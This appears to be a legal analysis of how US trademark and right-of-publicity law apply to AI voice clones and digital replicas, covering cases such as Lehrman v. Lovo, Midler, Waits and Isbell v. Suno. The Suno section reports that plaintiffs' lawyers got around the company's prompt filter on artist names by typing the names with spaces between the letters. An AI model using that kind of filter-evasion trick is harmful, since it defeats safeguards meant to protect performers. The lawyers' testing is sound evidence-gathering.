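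Tushnet questions the idea that celebrity endorsements are an exception to the ordinary trademark rule. At least in advertising, she writes, the service of endorsement "seems like the trademark use". Listeners who recognise a famous voice may infer that the speaker stands behind the product, and an advertiser who hires that voice is paying partly for that inference. The voice then serves the function the Lanham Act requires of a mark, so the celebrity cases follow the ordinary rule.

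This objection would probably not have saved Lehrman's claim. Lovo sold his clone as a narrator named Kyle Snow, and most subscribers presumably wanted a pleasant voice, not Paul Lehrman's approval. But the objection does suggest that the decision should not extend to a film star who narrates car advertisements, where the advertiser is buying both a skilled reading and an endorsement. The judge's test depends on which function is primary, and he did not explain how to rank them in such a case.

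His example of the innocent newcomer is also less troubling than it seems. Intent is not an element of the claim, but good faith is one of the *Polaroid* factors, so judges can already treat a newcomer with a similar voice differently from a company that clones a voice from someone's recordings.

The actors also brought a false advertising claim under section 43(a)(1)(B), which does not require a mark. It failed because Lovo had openly marketed the voices as synthetic clones. Lovo had also told subscribers that the voices came with full commercial rights, but the judge held that this part of the Act covers false statements about a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin", not about its licensing.

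### Registering a sound or an image

Registration gives an owner nationwide rights and makes them easier to prove, but the USPTO examines each application first. The sound must be distinctive. An unusual sound may qualify immediately, whereas an ordinary one needs evidence that the public associates it with a single source. The sound must also not be functional, which rules out the beep of an alarm clock. Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift’s ‘Bad Blood’ With AI Proves Sound Trademarks’ Rise* (2026), written by lawyers at Reed Smith, applies the functionality rule to films. A tagline that promotes a film can probably be a trademark, but dialogue heard only in the film probably cannot, because it is part of the product.

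An applicant for a sound mark submits a recording and a written description. Motion marks, which are short moving images, also need a description. These descriptions can be very precise. Tucker Ellis' *Alright, Alright, Alright™* reproduces the entry for the Tarzan yell, which describes about ten sounds by length, musical interval and vocal register (chest or falsetto).

The mark must also be in use in commerce. Applicants may apply before using the mark if they intend to use it, but the office will not register it until they file a statement of use with a specimen, a real example of how customers encounter the mark. For services, the specimen must show a direct association between the mark and the service. The rules for goods have loosened somewhat. The battery maker Duracell applied to register a short musical signature it said it had used since 1974. Its specimen consisted of audio messages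 played in shops that sold its batteries. CLL's *Musical Notes Played over Retail Store Speakers Held a Registrable Trademark* recounts that the examiner refused registration, but the office's appeal board accepted the evidence in 2023.

Section 2(c) of the Lanham Act also bars the trademark office from registering a mark containing a name, portrait or signature that identifies a particular living person without that person's written consent. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the part of this rule that covers names, ruling against a lawyer who wanted to register "Trump too small" for shirts. A partial name can be enough to require consent. Taylor Swift's company registered "Taylor's Version" for fashion accessories in 2025 with her consent on record, according to GleanMark's *TAYLOR'S VERSION Trademark*.

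Section 2(c) does not mention voices. A stranger who applied to register an AI clone of an actor's voice saying a catchphrase would need consent under that section only if the clip also contained the actor's name. Section 2(a) might still bar the registration, because it prohibits marks that falsely suggest a connection with a person, living or dead. It is especially important to estates because the consent requirement in section 2(c) ends at death, except for former presidents with a surviving widow.

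### What celebrities have filed

Several performers have used this system in response to AI. Their main filings are as follows.

| Applicant | Filed | What the marks consist of | Response of the USPTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew McConaughey, through J.K. Livin Brands | December 2023 | Four sound marks and four visual marks | Registered all eight between August and December 2025 |
| Taylor Swift, through TAS Rights Management | 24 April 2026 | "Hey, it's Taylor Swift", "Hey, it's Taylor" and a stage photograph | Still pending in September 2026 |
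| Lionel Richie, through RichLion Holdings | 11 June 2026 | Four spoken phrases from his songs | No decision reported |
| Backstreet Boys | 24 June 2026 | "Hi, we're the Backstreet Boys" | No decision reported |

McConaughey's sound marks include the line "Alright, alright, alright", which he improvised in the 1993 film *Dazed and Confused*, and a recording of him saying "Just keep livin', right? I mean, what else are we gonna do?" Friedberg and Pai's *Trademarks, Right of Publicity, and the Emerging Trend to Protect Celebrity Identity* reports that the visual marks use photographs and videos of him. USPTO data in GleanMark's *J.K. Livin Brands, Inc* show that half the registrations cover entertainment services, such as acting and personal appearances, and half cover downloadable recordings. His company had already registered the words "Alright Alright Alright" for clothing in 2018.

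*Serial #98325529 Trademark* gives the history of the registration that covers "Alright, alright, alright" for entertainment services. The company filed a statement of use in January 2025. The office objected in June and issued a final refusal on 26 September. Three days later the company asked the office to reconsider, and on 30 September the office accepted the statement. The timing suggests that the dispute was about the evidence of use. That evidence could matter again if McConaughey sues, because a defendant can ask a court to cancel a registration. Tucker Ellis notes that the claimed use consists mainly of a personal website with a clip of McConaughey repeating the phrase next to a list of his acting and production credits.

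Swift's evidence looks stronger in this respect. Both of her recordings open with the phrase and then promote her music, so the greeting introduces an advertisement much as a jingle would. The third application covers an image of her on a pink stage with a pink guitar, in an iridescent bodysuit and silver boots. Quarles' *Taylor Swift’s Trademark Filings for Her Voice and Image* reports that Swift expressly consented to the voice filing, as section 2(c) would require because the clips contain her name.

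Richie has a harder task, because most listeners probably hear his phrases as lyrics. Music Business Worldwide's *Lionel Richie files to trademark the sound of his voice* reports that the phrases include "Hello, is it me you're looking for?" and "Easy like Sunday morning", and that he filed on the basis of intended use. In *Lionel Richie Files Trademarks to Protect His Voice From AI*, the trademark firm Gerben IP expects the trademark office to demand evidence that the sounds work as trademarks "rather than simply famous lyrics". The Backstreet Boys followed Swift's model with a greeting that names the band.

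### How far a registered clip reaches

The owner of a registered mark can object to exact copies and also to similar signs that, when used for related goods or services, are likely to confuse buyers. In Gerben IP's *Josh Gerben Analyzes Taylor Swift’s New Anti-AI Trademark Applications for the BBC*, Gerben concludes from this that a registration would, in theory, let Swift sue over any AI imitation of her voice that resembles the registered clip.

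The Reed Smith lawyers' narrower view seems more persuasive. They write in Bloomberg Government that a clone that does not use the registered phrase will usually fall outside the mark. The registration covers only a few words spoken in a certain way. If Swift registers "Hey, it's Taylor" and someone clones her voice to read a recipe, the two recordings share a timbre but no words. Treating the timbre as the mark would give her a general right in her voice, which the office never examined. *Pirone* supports this view, since registering Ruth's name gave his daughters no control over photographs of him.

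McConaughey's trademark registration describes the mark as "a man saying 'ALRIGHT ALRIGHT ALRIGHT'" and specifies which syllables are higher in pitch, according to The Independent. It does not mention the qualities that distinguish his voice from another man's. A stranger who repeats the line with the same changes in pitch may therefore come closer to the registered mark than a perfect clone of McConaughey's voice reading the news.

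Infringement also depends partly on how closely the goods or services are related. McConaughey's marks cover acting, appearances and recordings, and a fraudulent investment advertisement may be too distant from those. He could challenge the advertisement without the registrations, though, because a fake recommendation is a typical subject for a false endorsement claim under section 43(a), whatever words the clone uses.

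Registration may be most useful before anyone goes to court. Tucker Ellis suggests that the threat of a federal lawsuit could deter some misuse, and a registration is easier to cite in a complaint than an unregistered right that a court has not yet recognised. Friedberg and Pai found that no court had tested the McConaughey or Swift marks against AI. The law professor Jennifer Rothman told *The Washington Post*, as quoted by Currier, that registered voice clips will probably encourage more actors and singers to claim "that their voice itself is a mark".

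### Artistic works and the *Rogers* test

Films, songs and paintings often refer to real people, and trademark claims could suppress much of this work if every reference had to go to a jury. The Second Circuit addressed this problem in *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989). Federico Fellini had made *Ginger and Fred*, a film about two Italian dancers who once imitated Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued, arguing that the title falsely implied she was involved or that the film was about her.

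The court held that the Lanham Act applies to an artistic work's title only if the title has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. Fellini's title was plainly relevant to his film and contained no explicit claim that Rogers had approved it, so she lost. Other courts later extended the test from titles to the contents of artistic works.

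A claim can fail under the *Rogers* test even when there is evidence of confusion. In *ETW*, Woods's company had a survey in which 62 per cent of people shown the print thought he was connected with it or had approved it. The Sixth Circuit applied *Rogers* to the false endorsement claim and still ruled for the publisher, because the likeness was artistically relevant and the print contained no explicit claim that Woods had endorsed it. The dissenting judge would have let a jury consider the survey.

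The Supreme Court narrowed the *Rogers* test in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023). VIP sold a squeaky dog toy called Bad Spaniels, shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, that replaced "Old No. 7" with "The Old No. 2 on your Tennessee carpet". A lower court had treated the toy as expressive and applied *Rogers*. The justices unanimously held that the test does not apply when a defendant uses someone else's mark as a mark for its own goods, even if the use is also a joke. Courts still consider the joke when they assess confusion, since people seldom think a company is mocking itself. The Court did not decide whether *Rogers* is sound in other cases, and three justices wrote separately that they doubted it.

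A film-maker who uses a digital replica of a dead singer to portray them can therefore still invoke *Rogers* in courts that accept it. An app that sells a synthetic voice under the singer's name probably cannot, because it uses the name as a brand. A channel named after a performer and hosted by their replica would be harder to classify, because its name both identifies the source of the programmes and describes their subject. Tushnet thinks the Supreme Court went too far in treating even a partial trademark use as harmful. She calls this "complete nonsense" unless plaintiffs must also show that the confusion matters to buyers. She sees *Lehrman* as part of a wider trend since *Jack Daniel's* of judges limiting trademark claims by requiring use as a mark.

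### *Dastar* and the origin of a performance

A performer might instead argue that a voice clone's output carries a false designation of origin because the voice originated with the performer. The Supreme Court made this argument difficult in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had owned a 1949 television series about the Second World War but did not renew its copyright. Dastar copied and edited the series, then sold it on videotape as its own work without crediting the original. Fox's side argued that this misrepresented where the tapes came from.

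The Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical items sold, here Dastar, and not the author of the ideas or expression they contain. Otherwise, the Lanham Act could give authors a perpetual right over works whose copyright had expired.

Judge Oetken relied on this reasoning in *Lehrman*. He thought that letting the actors control later uses of their voices merely because the voices began with them would create a claim for something like plagiarism. *Dastar* leaves more room for a claim about approval, because section 43(a) separately covers confusion over sponsorship. A singer can still complain that an advertisement makes it look as if she endorsed a drink, but she cannot use the word "origin" to claim a right to credit for her style of singing.

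### Claims by estates

A trademark can remain valid after the person it identifies dies, so an estate can also sue under the Lanham Act. This is useful in states with no postmortem right of publicity. The estate must show that it holds the rights and has a commercial interest, such as a licensing business, that the defendant's conduct is likely to harm. It must also show that people still recognise the performer and are likely to be confused.

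Federal judges in New York have recognised such claims over merchandise, including T-shirts bearing Bruce Lee's image and clothing and glassware bearing Marilyn Monroe's. Johnny Cash's estate brought a Lanham Act claim over an alleged sound-alike in an advertisement. But an estate has no trademark claim over a picture that merely tells buyers what a product contains, as the daughters' defeat in *Pirone* shows.

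Nobody believes that Monroe personally approved a new set of glasses, so confusion after a person's death depends on whether buyers think the estate approved the product. Licensing has made that belief more plausible. Cravens and Stott note that the AI audio company ElevenLabs runs a marketplace where customers can license voices associated with John Wayne and Stan Lee. People who know that such licences exist may assume that any convincing replica has one.

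### What a label can do

A false endorsement claim depends on confusion, so a clear label can weaken it. "Not authorised by the performer or the estate" addresses that confusion more directly than "AI-generated", because a performer may have approved the use of AI. James Earl Jones, for example, authorised Lucasfilm to re-create his voice with AI.

The label must also be easy to notice. Some versions of the advertisement in *Allen* credited a celebrity look-alike agency in small print. Judge Motley found this inadequate, partly because readers who knew the man was a double still could not tell whether Allen had approved the advertisement. But she said Boroff could keep working as a look-alike where the context made it completely clear that Allen was not involved, for example through a bold and unequivocal disclaimer.

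A label in an online video's caption may disappear when someone reposts the video. A label spoken in the recording or fixed to the picture is harder to remove. Cravens and Stott also warn that an "AI-generated" label "is not a license". The label may be a defense to a claim that depends on confusion, but many right-of-publicity claims do not require confusion, and a performer can win those even if every viewer knew the replica was fake.

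## The right of publicity: control over commercial use of identity

The right of publicity covers identity itself, so plaintiffs do not need to own a recording and usually do not need to show that buyers were confused. The elements they must prove vary by state.

The term "right of publicity" comes from a 1953 dispute between two chewing-gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had exclusive contracts to use certain baseball players' photographs with its gum, and its rival Topps used photographs of the same players. Topps argued that a player had only a right of privacy, which protected his feelings and which he could not transfer to a company. In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc*, Judge Frank (1953) rejected that argument and recognised a separate, transferable right. He observed that many actors and ball-players did not mind appearing in advertisements but would "feel sorely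 deprived" if nobody paid them for it, and that they could earn little unless they could promise one advertiser exclusive use. Frank's court, the Second Circuit, was interpreting New York law. New York's highest court later took a narrower view, holding in *Stephano v. News Group* (1984) that the right exists in that state only under the Civil Rights Law.

### California and New York compared

New York passed its statute in 1903, a year after the state's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had put on advertising posters without her consent. Rosenthal and Werbin, two lawyers who have summarised the state's case law, note that nobody applied the phrase "right of publicity" to the statute until fifty years later. Under sections 50 and 51, a living plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice in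 New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent.

California has two versions of the right, and a plaintiff can claim under both. Under the common-law version, the plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, gained some advantage from it, had no consent and caused an injury. The statutory version, section 3344 of the Civil Code, applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without prior consent, either on products or to advertise or sell something.

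| | California common law | California Civil Code 3344 | New York Civil Rights Law 50 and 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Covers deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice | Covers the person's own voice but not a sound-alike's | Covers voice, which one federal trial judge has read to include recognisable clones |
| Intent | No general requirement, but a sound-alike claim needs deliberate imitation | The use must be knowing | No requirement for ordinary damages; a knowing use can lead to extra damages |
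| Commercial use | Any use to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise" | Use on or in products, or to advertise or sell products or services | Use for advertising or trade |

The rules on intent could matter a good deal for synthetic voices. Suppose an advertiser licenses a stock voice from a software company without knowing that it clones a real actor's voice. The advertiser would have a defence under California's section 3344, but in New York it might still owe the actor damages.

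### Midler and Waits: voice and style

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made nineteen television commercials for Ford, set to popular songs of the 1970s. It wanted the original singers but could not get them for ten of the commercials, so it used sound-alikes. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down as soon as he heard that the job was a commercial. The agency then played Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance" for Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Friends who heard the commercial told Hedwig they had thought the singer was Midler.

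The agency had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's name or picture. The trial judge likened its conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against it. On appeal, Judge Noonan agreed in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988) that section 3344 did not apply, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and a "likeness" is a visual image.

The common law helped Midler more. In an earlier case, a cigarette commercial showed the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher in his car. His face was not visible, but some viewers recognised the car by its markings, and the court held that the advertiser had used his identity. Noonan considered a voice more personal than a car's decoration. He also asked why the agency would have approached Midler, and then hired someone to imitate her, if her voice had no value to it.

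Under his narrow ruling, a seller commits a tort in California by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, but not every vocal imitation in an advertisement is unlawful. A jury awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency in October 1989, and the Supreme Court let the award stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

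Tom Waits's case began three months after the *Midler* decision. The agency Tracy-Locke was preparing a radio commercial for Frito-Lay's SalsaRio Doritos, inspired by Waits's "Step Right Up", a song that makes fun of advertising. It hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent over ten years perfecting his imitation of Waits's gravelly voice. The facts in Judge Boochever's 1992 appeal opinion, *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.*, are unusually bad for the defendants. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he might not get the job because he sounded too much like Waits. The executive producer had once tried to hire Waits for a Diet Coke commercial and knew that he refused to do commercials, so he recorded an alternative version with another singer as a precaution. On the day of release, an agency executive spoke to a lawyer by phone for ten minutes but did not mention that the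 singer sounded like Waits. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version after the agency promised to cover any legal liability.

The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the imitation: $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for distress, and $75,000 for damage to his reputation and future publicity value. Waits had publicly opposed musicians doing commercials, so this one made him look like a hypocrite, and he spent days telephoning friends to tell them he was not the singer. The jury added $2 million in punitive damages, $1.5 million of it against the agency. The appeals court upheld these awards and noted that the agency's staff had known about *Midler* and gone ahead anyway. It cancelled a further $100,000 awarded under the Lanham Act because it duplicated the other damages.

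The defendants admitted copying Waits's style but denied imitating his voice. Waits's lawyer agreed that the law did not protect style. The trial judge told the jury that the imitation had to be close enough for people familiar with Waits's voice to believe he was singing. It was not enough that the commercial reminded them of him or that they thought the singer sounded like him.

"Voice" here means a sound that listeners attribute to a particular person, while "style" covers things that other musicians are free to adopt, such as genre, arrangement and manner of writing. The two are hard to separate in practice. The defendants' experts testified that a similar style makes a voice easier to recognise. This seems right, since Carter's growl presumably sounded more like Waits in a song modelled on "Step Right Up" than it would have in ordinary speech. The Los Angeles Times confused the two,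 reporting that advertisers could no longer deliberately imitate a well-known singer's "distinctive" style, which is broader than what the judges held.

Nancy Sinatra sued Goodyear over a commercial that used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'", arguing that the public identified the song and its arrangement with her. She lost, partly because Goodyear's side had paid for a licence to the song. The World Intellectual Property Organization article *In the Courts* (2007) contrasts her case with Waits's, in which imitating a distinctive voice was enough for him to win.

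Guitarists soon tried to extend *Midler* to instruments. Carlos Santana sued Miller Beer over a commercial that imitated his guitar playing on "Black Magic Woman", but he settled, so no court decided whether a guitarist's sound can identify a person as a voice does.

### White v. Samsung: a robot in a wig

Samsung ran a series of humorous advertisements set in the future to suggest that its products would still be in use. One showed a robot in a blonde wig, evening gown and jewellery next to a board like the one on the television game show *Wheel of Fortune*, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, had not agreed to the advertisement and sued.

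The Ninth Circuit rejected White's claim under section 3344 in 1992 because a robot with mechanical features was not her likeness. It allowed her common-law and false endorsement claims to proceed. The judges reasoned that if the law prohibited only a fixed list of ways to use someone's identity, advertisers would invent another. The wig, the gown and the board each did little to identify White, but together they pointed to her. A jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*.

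Judge Alex Kozinski dissented in 1993, when the full court declined to rehear the case. He thought the decision made it unlawful for an advertiser merely to remind the public of a celebrity. He argued that new work always borrows from older work, and that copyright allows for this through limits such as fair use, while the new right had no comparable limits. He also pointed out that viewers recognised White mainly from the game-show set, so he believed the court had given her a right in her job rather than her appearance.

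His last point is persuasive because, without the board, the robot could have been almost any glamorous blonde woman, and White did not own the programme's set. However, viewers had also recognised Motschenbacher from his surroundings, so the decision was not a complete departure from earlier law. *White* matters for AI imitations because nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, whereas Waits had to show that listeners would mistake Carter for him.

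### Lohan v. Take-Two: a digital character as a portrait

New York's highest court considered computer-generated people in *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018). The actress Lindsay Lohan sued the maker of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* over a character called Lacey Jonas, a celebrity trying to escape photographers, and over two pictures of a young blonde woman. One picture shows the woman taking a selfie in a bikini, and the other shows a police officer searching her. Lohan alleged that the character and both pictures depicted her.

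The court accepted that a computer-generated image, including a game avatar, can be a "portrait" under the Civil Rights Law. It ruled against Lohan because it found that the images were generic satire of a young woman at the beach and that nobody could recognise them as her. A game company could therefore be liable for a realistic digital replica of an actress, but not for a character who shares only her hair colour and problems with photographers.

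### The New York claim in Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage relied on *Lohan* in their suit over Lovo's voice clones. Lovo argued that the Civil Rights Law did not cover replicas of living people, because in 2021 the legislature had expressly added protection against digital replicas of the dead. Judge Oetken rejected this argument in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, reasoning that the legislature had no need to mention digital images of living people because *Lohan* had already established that the law covered them. He also saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture". If anything, he thought "voice" was broader, because it does not suggest any particular medium.

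Lovo had given the clones invented names, and New York judges have often dismissed claims over fictional characters who share some traits with a real person. Oetken distinguished those cases because the actors alleged that Lovo had copied their entire voices, not just their tone or pitch. He wrote that allowing a false name as a defence would create "a massive, judicially created loophole". The actors had also adequately alleged that people could recognise the clones, since Lovo had advertised its voices as "practically indistinguishable" from real ones.

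These claims must be brought within one year, and Lovo had published much of the material more than a year before the suit. A new publication can restart the period, however. Oetken thought this exception might well apply to software that keeps producing new speech in a person's voice, but he left the question for later. If other judges apply the exception this way, people who discover a clone years after its release may still be able to sue.

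He also found that Lovo had plausibly used the voices for advertising and trade, through its investor presentation, promotional articles and tutorials.

Tushnet doubts that Lovo's product itself counts as a "trade" use. She reads the New York cases to mean that the law covers little besides advertising, and she asks how much of the actors' loss came from Lovo's advertisements rather than its software. If she is right, the actors might recover very little, because subscribers could keep replacing them with clones as long as Lovo did not use the clones to promote itself. Lovo might even be able to defend the advertisements, since New York allows a seller to show what is in a lawful product. Oetken suggested that Lovo's subscribers could also be liable, but Tushnet would limit this to those who use a clone in their own advertising or trade.

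Some case law weighs against Tushnet's reading, which may be too narrow for voice clones. In *Brinkley v. Casablancas* (1981), a New York appeals court ruled for the model Christie Brinkley against people who had sold a poster of her without her written consent. The poster was the product, and buyers paid for her picture. A subscription to Lehrman's voice resembles that poster more than it resembles a novel or film in which a real person appears.

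### Isbell v. Suno: the hard case

Lovo allegedly sold clones of two particular people, but Suno sells a system that can generate almost any kind of song, so it is harder to say when Suno uses someone's identity. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell sued Suno in federal court in Boston on 31 August 2026. The other plaintiffs are the blues musician Guy Forsyth, the saxophonist Eduardo Calle and David Lowery, the singer in Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker. The four want to represent other musicians, living and dead, whose names Suno accepts as prompts. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* points out that the suit has 17 counts and no copyright claim.

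The musicians' *Class Action Complaint* (Rose, Zelcs, Wallenstein and colleagues, 2026) alleges that Suno collected recordings along with the performers' names, converted the sound into numerical codes and trained a model to associate those codes with text. When a user types a musician's name, the model allegedly produces the traits it has learned to connect with that person. The musicians' lawyers acknowledge that they cannot determine Suno's exact process from public information.

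Suno has said that it does not use artists' names as a category of training data and that its filters block them in prompts. The lawyers report that the filter let many names through, and that others got through with spaces between the letters. Responding to the suit, a Suno spokesperson said the company exists to help people make original music, "not to trade on anyone's name", according to Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026).

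The table lists some of the songs that the lawyers obtained by entering only a name.

| Name entered | What Suno allegedly produced | What the example mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Isbell | "Paper Bell", an Americana song with fingerpicked guitar, clear male vocals and a country twang | Style, with a general resemblance in voice |
| Ed Calle | Two Latin jazz songs called "Ed Calle", with pictures of a saxophone and palm trees | Name and style |
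| Buddy Guy | "Stone Blues in My Shoes", a Chicago blues song whose vocals resemble his in timbre, register and phrasing | Voice and style |
| Tom Waits, with spaces | "Tin Cup Psalm", a blues-rock song in a gravelly, half-growled voice | Voice and style |
| Michael Jackson, with spaces | "Glovebox Moonwalk", a 1980s-style dance song with a picture of a white glove | Associations, as in *White* |

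Most of the examples are better evidence of style than of voice. A competent songwriter might produce an Americana song with fingerpicked guitar after reading a short description of Isbell. The plaintiffs disclaim any right to "any genre, style, or musical idea". Calle's examples do not involve his voice, and it is unsettled whether a saxophonist's tone deserves the same protection as a voice.

The Guy and Waits examples come closer to *Midler*, but neither man is a named plaintiff. The lawyers also argue that their claims hold even where a song falls short of "the true talent it evokes". Such a song would not satisfy the instruction in *Waits*, which required listeners to believe that Waits himself was singing. The closest parallel to the older cases is a demonstration with the country group The Chicks. The lawyers saved the vocals from a song Suno had generated from the group's name, then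 had Suno use them to sing a Ford advertising slogan. This shows how easily someone could repeat what Young & Rubicam did, but no advertiser had done so.

The outputs may also have a less troubling explanation. A text model could convert Isbell's name into "Americana, acoustic guitar, male vocals" and pass only that description to the music model. Suno's software already does something similar when its filter works, replacing "taylor swift" with suggestions such as "Country Pop". To test this explanation, listeners who know Isbell's singing could compare songs made from his name with songs made from a description of his genre. If they hear Isbell equally often in both, using his name did not make the songs sound more like him.

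The claims based on names look stronger. Forsyth's and Calle's names appeared as the titles of songs that Suno generated, so the company cannot easily say that only the user mentioned them. The plaintiffs accept that a streaming service may use a musician's name to help listeners find that musician's work, but they object that Suno uses the name to supply a substitute. Their New York count relies on names and likenesses, not voices, so it does not require proof of a vocal match. Suno can still answer that a user chose the name and that a title is not an advertisement. Tushnet's doubt about products would also apply.

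The plaintiffs cite *White* to argue that a name, a song, a description and a picture can together evoke a person. This is a reasonable use of the precedent, and identifying the person is easier here because the user typed the name. But Kozinski's objection is also stronger here, because if a generated song infringes by reminding listeners of a musician, the right begins to cover the style the plaintiffs say they do not claim.

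The plaintiffs also argue that training was itself a use of their identities, whatever songs Suno generates. This seems the weakest of their publicity theories. The Illinois statute they rely on, for example, requires a "public use or holding out" of an attribute by which an ordinary viewer or listener can identify someone, and nobody can recognise Isbell from the numbers inside a model. The plaintiffs reply that Suno uses those numbers publicly whenever it generates a song. They add that it has promoted its product by saying it trained on essentially all the music available online, though that statement did not name any of them.

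A separate claim under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act does not depend on the question of style. That law restricts collecting voiceprints, which the lawyers define as measurements that can identify a person by voice, and it would apply even if Suno never generated a song. Suno will presumably dispute that its codes can identify anyone. None of the four named plaintiffs lives in Illinois, so Suno may also question whether they can bring this claim on behalf of musicians who do.

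If the publicity claims succeed, a record company's licence will not be enough to protect an AI developer. Suno's agreement with Warner Music already reflects this by letting artists decide whether their names, likenesses and voices can be used in new AI songs.

### Limits of the right

The *Isbell* plaintiffs invoke the laws of fourteen states and Puerto Rico, which differ on basic points such as whether they cover voice. Florida's statute covers a person's name, portrait, photograph or other likeness but does not mention voice. Pennsylvania's covers voice and any "substantially similar imitation", which would include most sound-alikes and clones. Texas common law protects the name and likeness of living people, while the state's statute lists voice but applies only to the dead.

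Most states also require some commercial use. Someone who clones a neighbour's voice as a cruel joke and sells nothing usually doesn't violate the right of publicity, although the neighbour may have a claim for defamation or invasion of privacy. The definition of commercial use also varies by state. The plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledge that Florida requires the use to promote something directly, while Illinois covers any public use in connection with the sale of a product.

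Some states protect only identities that already have commercial value. The lawyers cite Ohio, Texas and Tennessee's common law as examples. They list Pennsylvania as having no such requirement, but the statute they quote protects a person whose name or likeness "has commercial value". They suggest that Suno's response to a name proves that the name is valuable. But it may prove only that the name appeared in the training data, which also contains the names of many people whose identities have no commercial value.

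New York does not require a voice to be widely known, which helps working voice actors such as Lehrman and Sage. They would have more difficulty in California, because *Midler* protects only widely known voices against imitation. They could argue instead that a clone is their own "voice" under section 3344. Noonan rejected that argument for Midler because the voice in the commercial belonged to Hedwig, but the only human voice behind a clone is the actor's.

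## What survives death: postmortem rights and the digital replica statutes

A performer's estate can sue over a digital replica only if the right of publicity survives the performer's death. That depends first on whether the law treats it as a privacy right or a property right.

An invasion of privacy injures someone's feelings or dignity. The dead cannot suffer that injury, so the claim ends with them, and relatives generally cannot sue in their place. If the right of publicity is property, however, a singer can leave it to her children, who can license it, sell it or sue over its misuse. They may also owe tax on it. In 2021 the US Tax Court valued Michael Jackson's name and likeness at about $4.2 million on the day he died, after the IRS had argued for $161 million.

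Wisconsin still follows the privacy model. Its statute, as published by the Wisconsin State Legislature, bars using the name, portrait or picture of "any living person" for advertising or trade without written consent. A federal court there held in 1986 that heirs do not inherit the statutory right, according to the *Wisconsin* entry in Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, an online guide to state law.

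Courts may treat the right of publicity as property that a performer can sell while alive and still hold that it ends at death. *Post Mortem* (Norment, 2012) found that most states with a right of publicity regarded it as personal property but that only some let it pass to heirs. In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), the heirs of Bela Lugosi, who had played Dracula, sued the studio for licensing his likeness on merchandise. The California Supreme Court ruled that his right had ended when he died. The state legislature changed this in 1984 by passing what is now section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, which lets heirs inherit the right.

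### How long the right lasts

The table compares six states. The Tennessee and Indiana terms come from Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 47-25-1104* (2026) and *Indiana § 32-36-1-8* (2026), and the California entry comes from Counsel Stack's June 2026 copy of the code.

| State | Term after death | Who qualifies | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 70 years | People whose identity had commercial value at death or because of it, including those who died before the statute; courts also require a domicile whose law recognises the right | Heirs cannot recover damages for uses that occur before they register their claim with the state |
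| New York | 40 years | People domiciled in New York who died on or after 29 May 2021 and whose identity had commercial value | Heirs must register their claim before they can sue over a use |
| Tennessee | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | Anyone, famous or not | After the first 10 years, two years without commercial use end the right |
| Indiana | 100 years | People whose identity has commercial value, wherever they were domiciled | The use must occur in Indiana |
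| Illinois | 50 years | People who died after the state's Right of Publicity Act took effect on 1 January 1999 | The use must be commercial, apart from the newer rule on digital replicas |
| Wisconsin | None | Nobody | None |

These differences can matter even for very famous people. *SB 1111* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) cites film-makers' 2019 announcement that a digital replica of James Dean would appear in a new film. Dean died on 30 September 1955, so a 70-year term would have ended in September 2025, while Indiana's term runs until 2055.

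### Domicile and the Monroe case

In most states, the law of the performer's domicile at death decides whether the right of publicity passes to anyone, as *Jurisdictional Haze* (2016) explains. The rule comes from inheritance law, which usually applies the law of one place to all of a dead person's movable property. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002), the estate of Diana, Princess of Wales, sued under California's statute over souvenirs. The Ninth Circuit applied British law because Diana had been domiciled in Britain. British law had no postmortem right of publicity, so the estate lost.

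A person may have several homes but only one domicile, the place they treat as their permanent home. When Marilyn Monroe died on 5 August 1962, she had a furnished apartment in New York, which a housekeeper looked after, and a house in Los Angeles that she had bought while making a film. The Ninth Circuit's *Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012) describes what her estate later told various authorities about her domicile.

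Aaron Frosch, Monroe's executor, told California tax officials that she had been domiciled in New York, and submitted affidavits from four people who had known her, including her housekeeper and her former secretary. The officials accepted this, and the estate paid only $777.63 in California inheritance tax. In 1992 a woman named Nancy Miracle claimed to be Monroe's daughter and sought half the estate under California law. Anna Strasberg, the widow of Monroe's acting coach and by then the executor, replied that Monroe had undisputedly been domiciled in New York. That defeated the claim, because New York let children omitted from a will sue only if they were born after it was made.

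In 2005 a company managed by Strasberg sued the archives of two photographers, Milton Greene and Tom Kelley, for selling pictures of Monroe without the company's consent. The trial judge ruled in May 2007 that Monroe could not have left anyone a right that did not exist when she died. Her will did not mention publicity rights, so they could have passed only through its residual clause, which covered everything not listed elsewhere.

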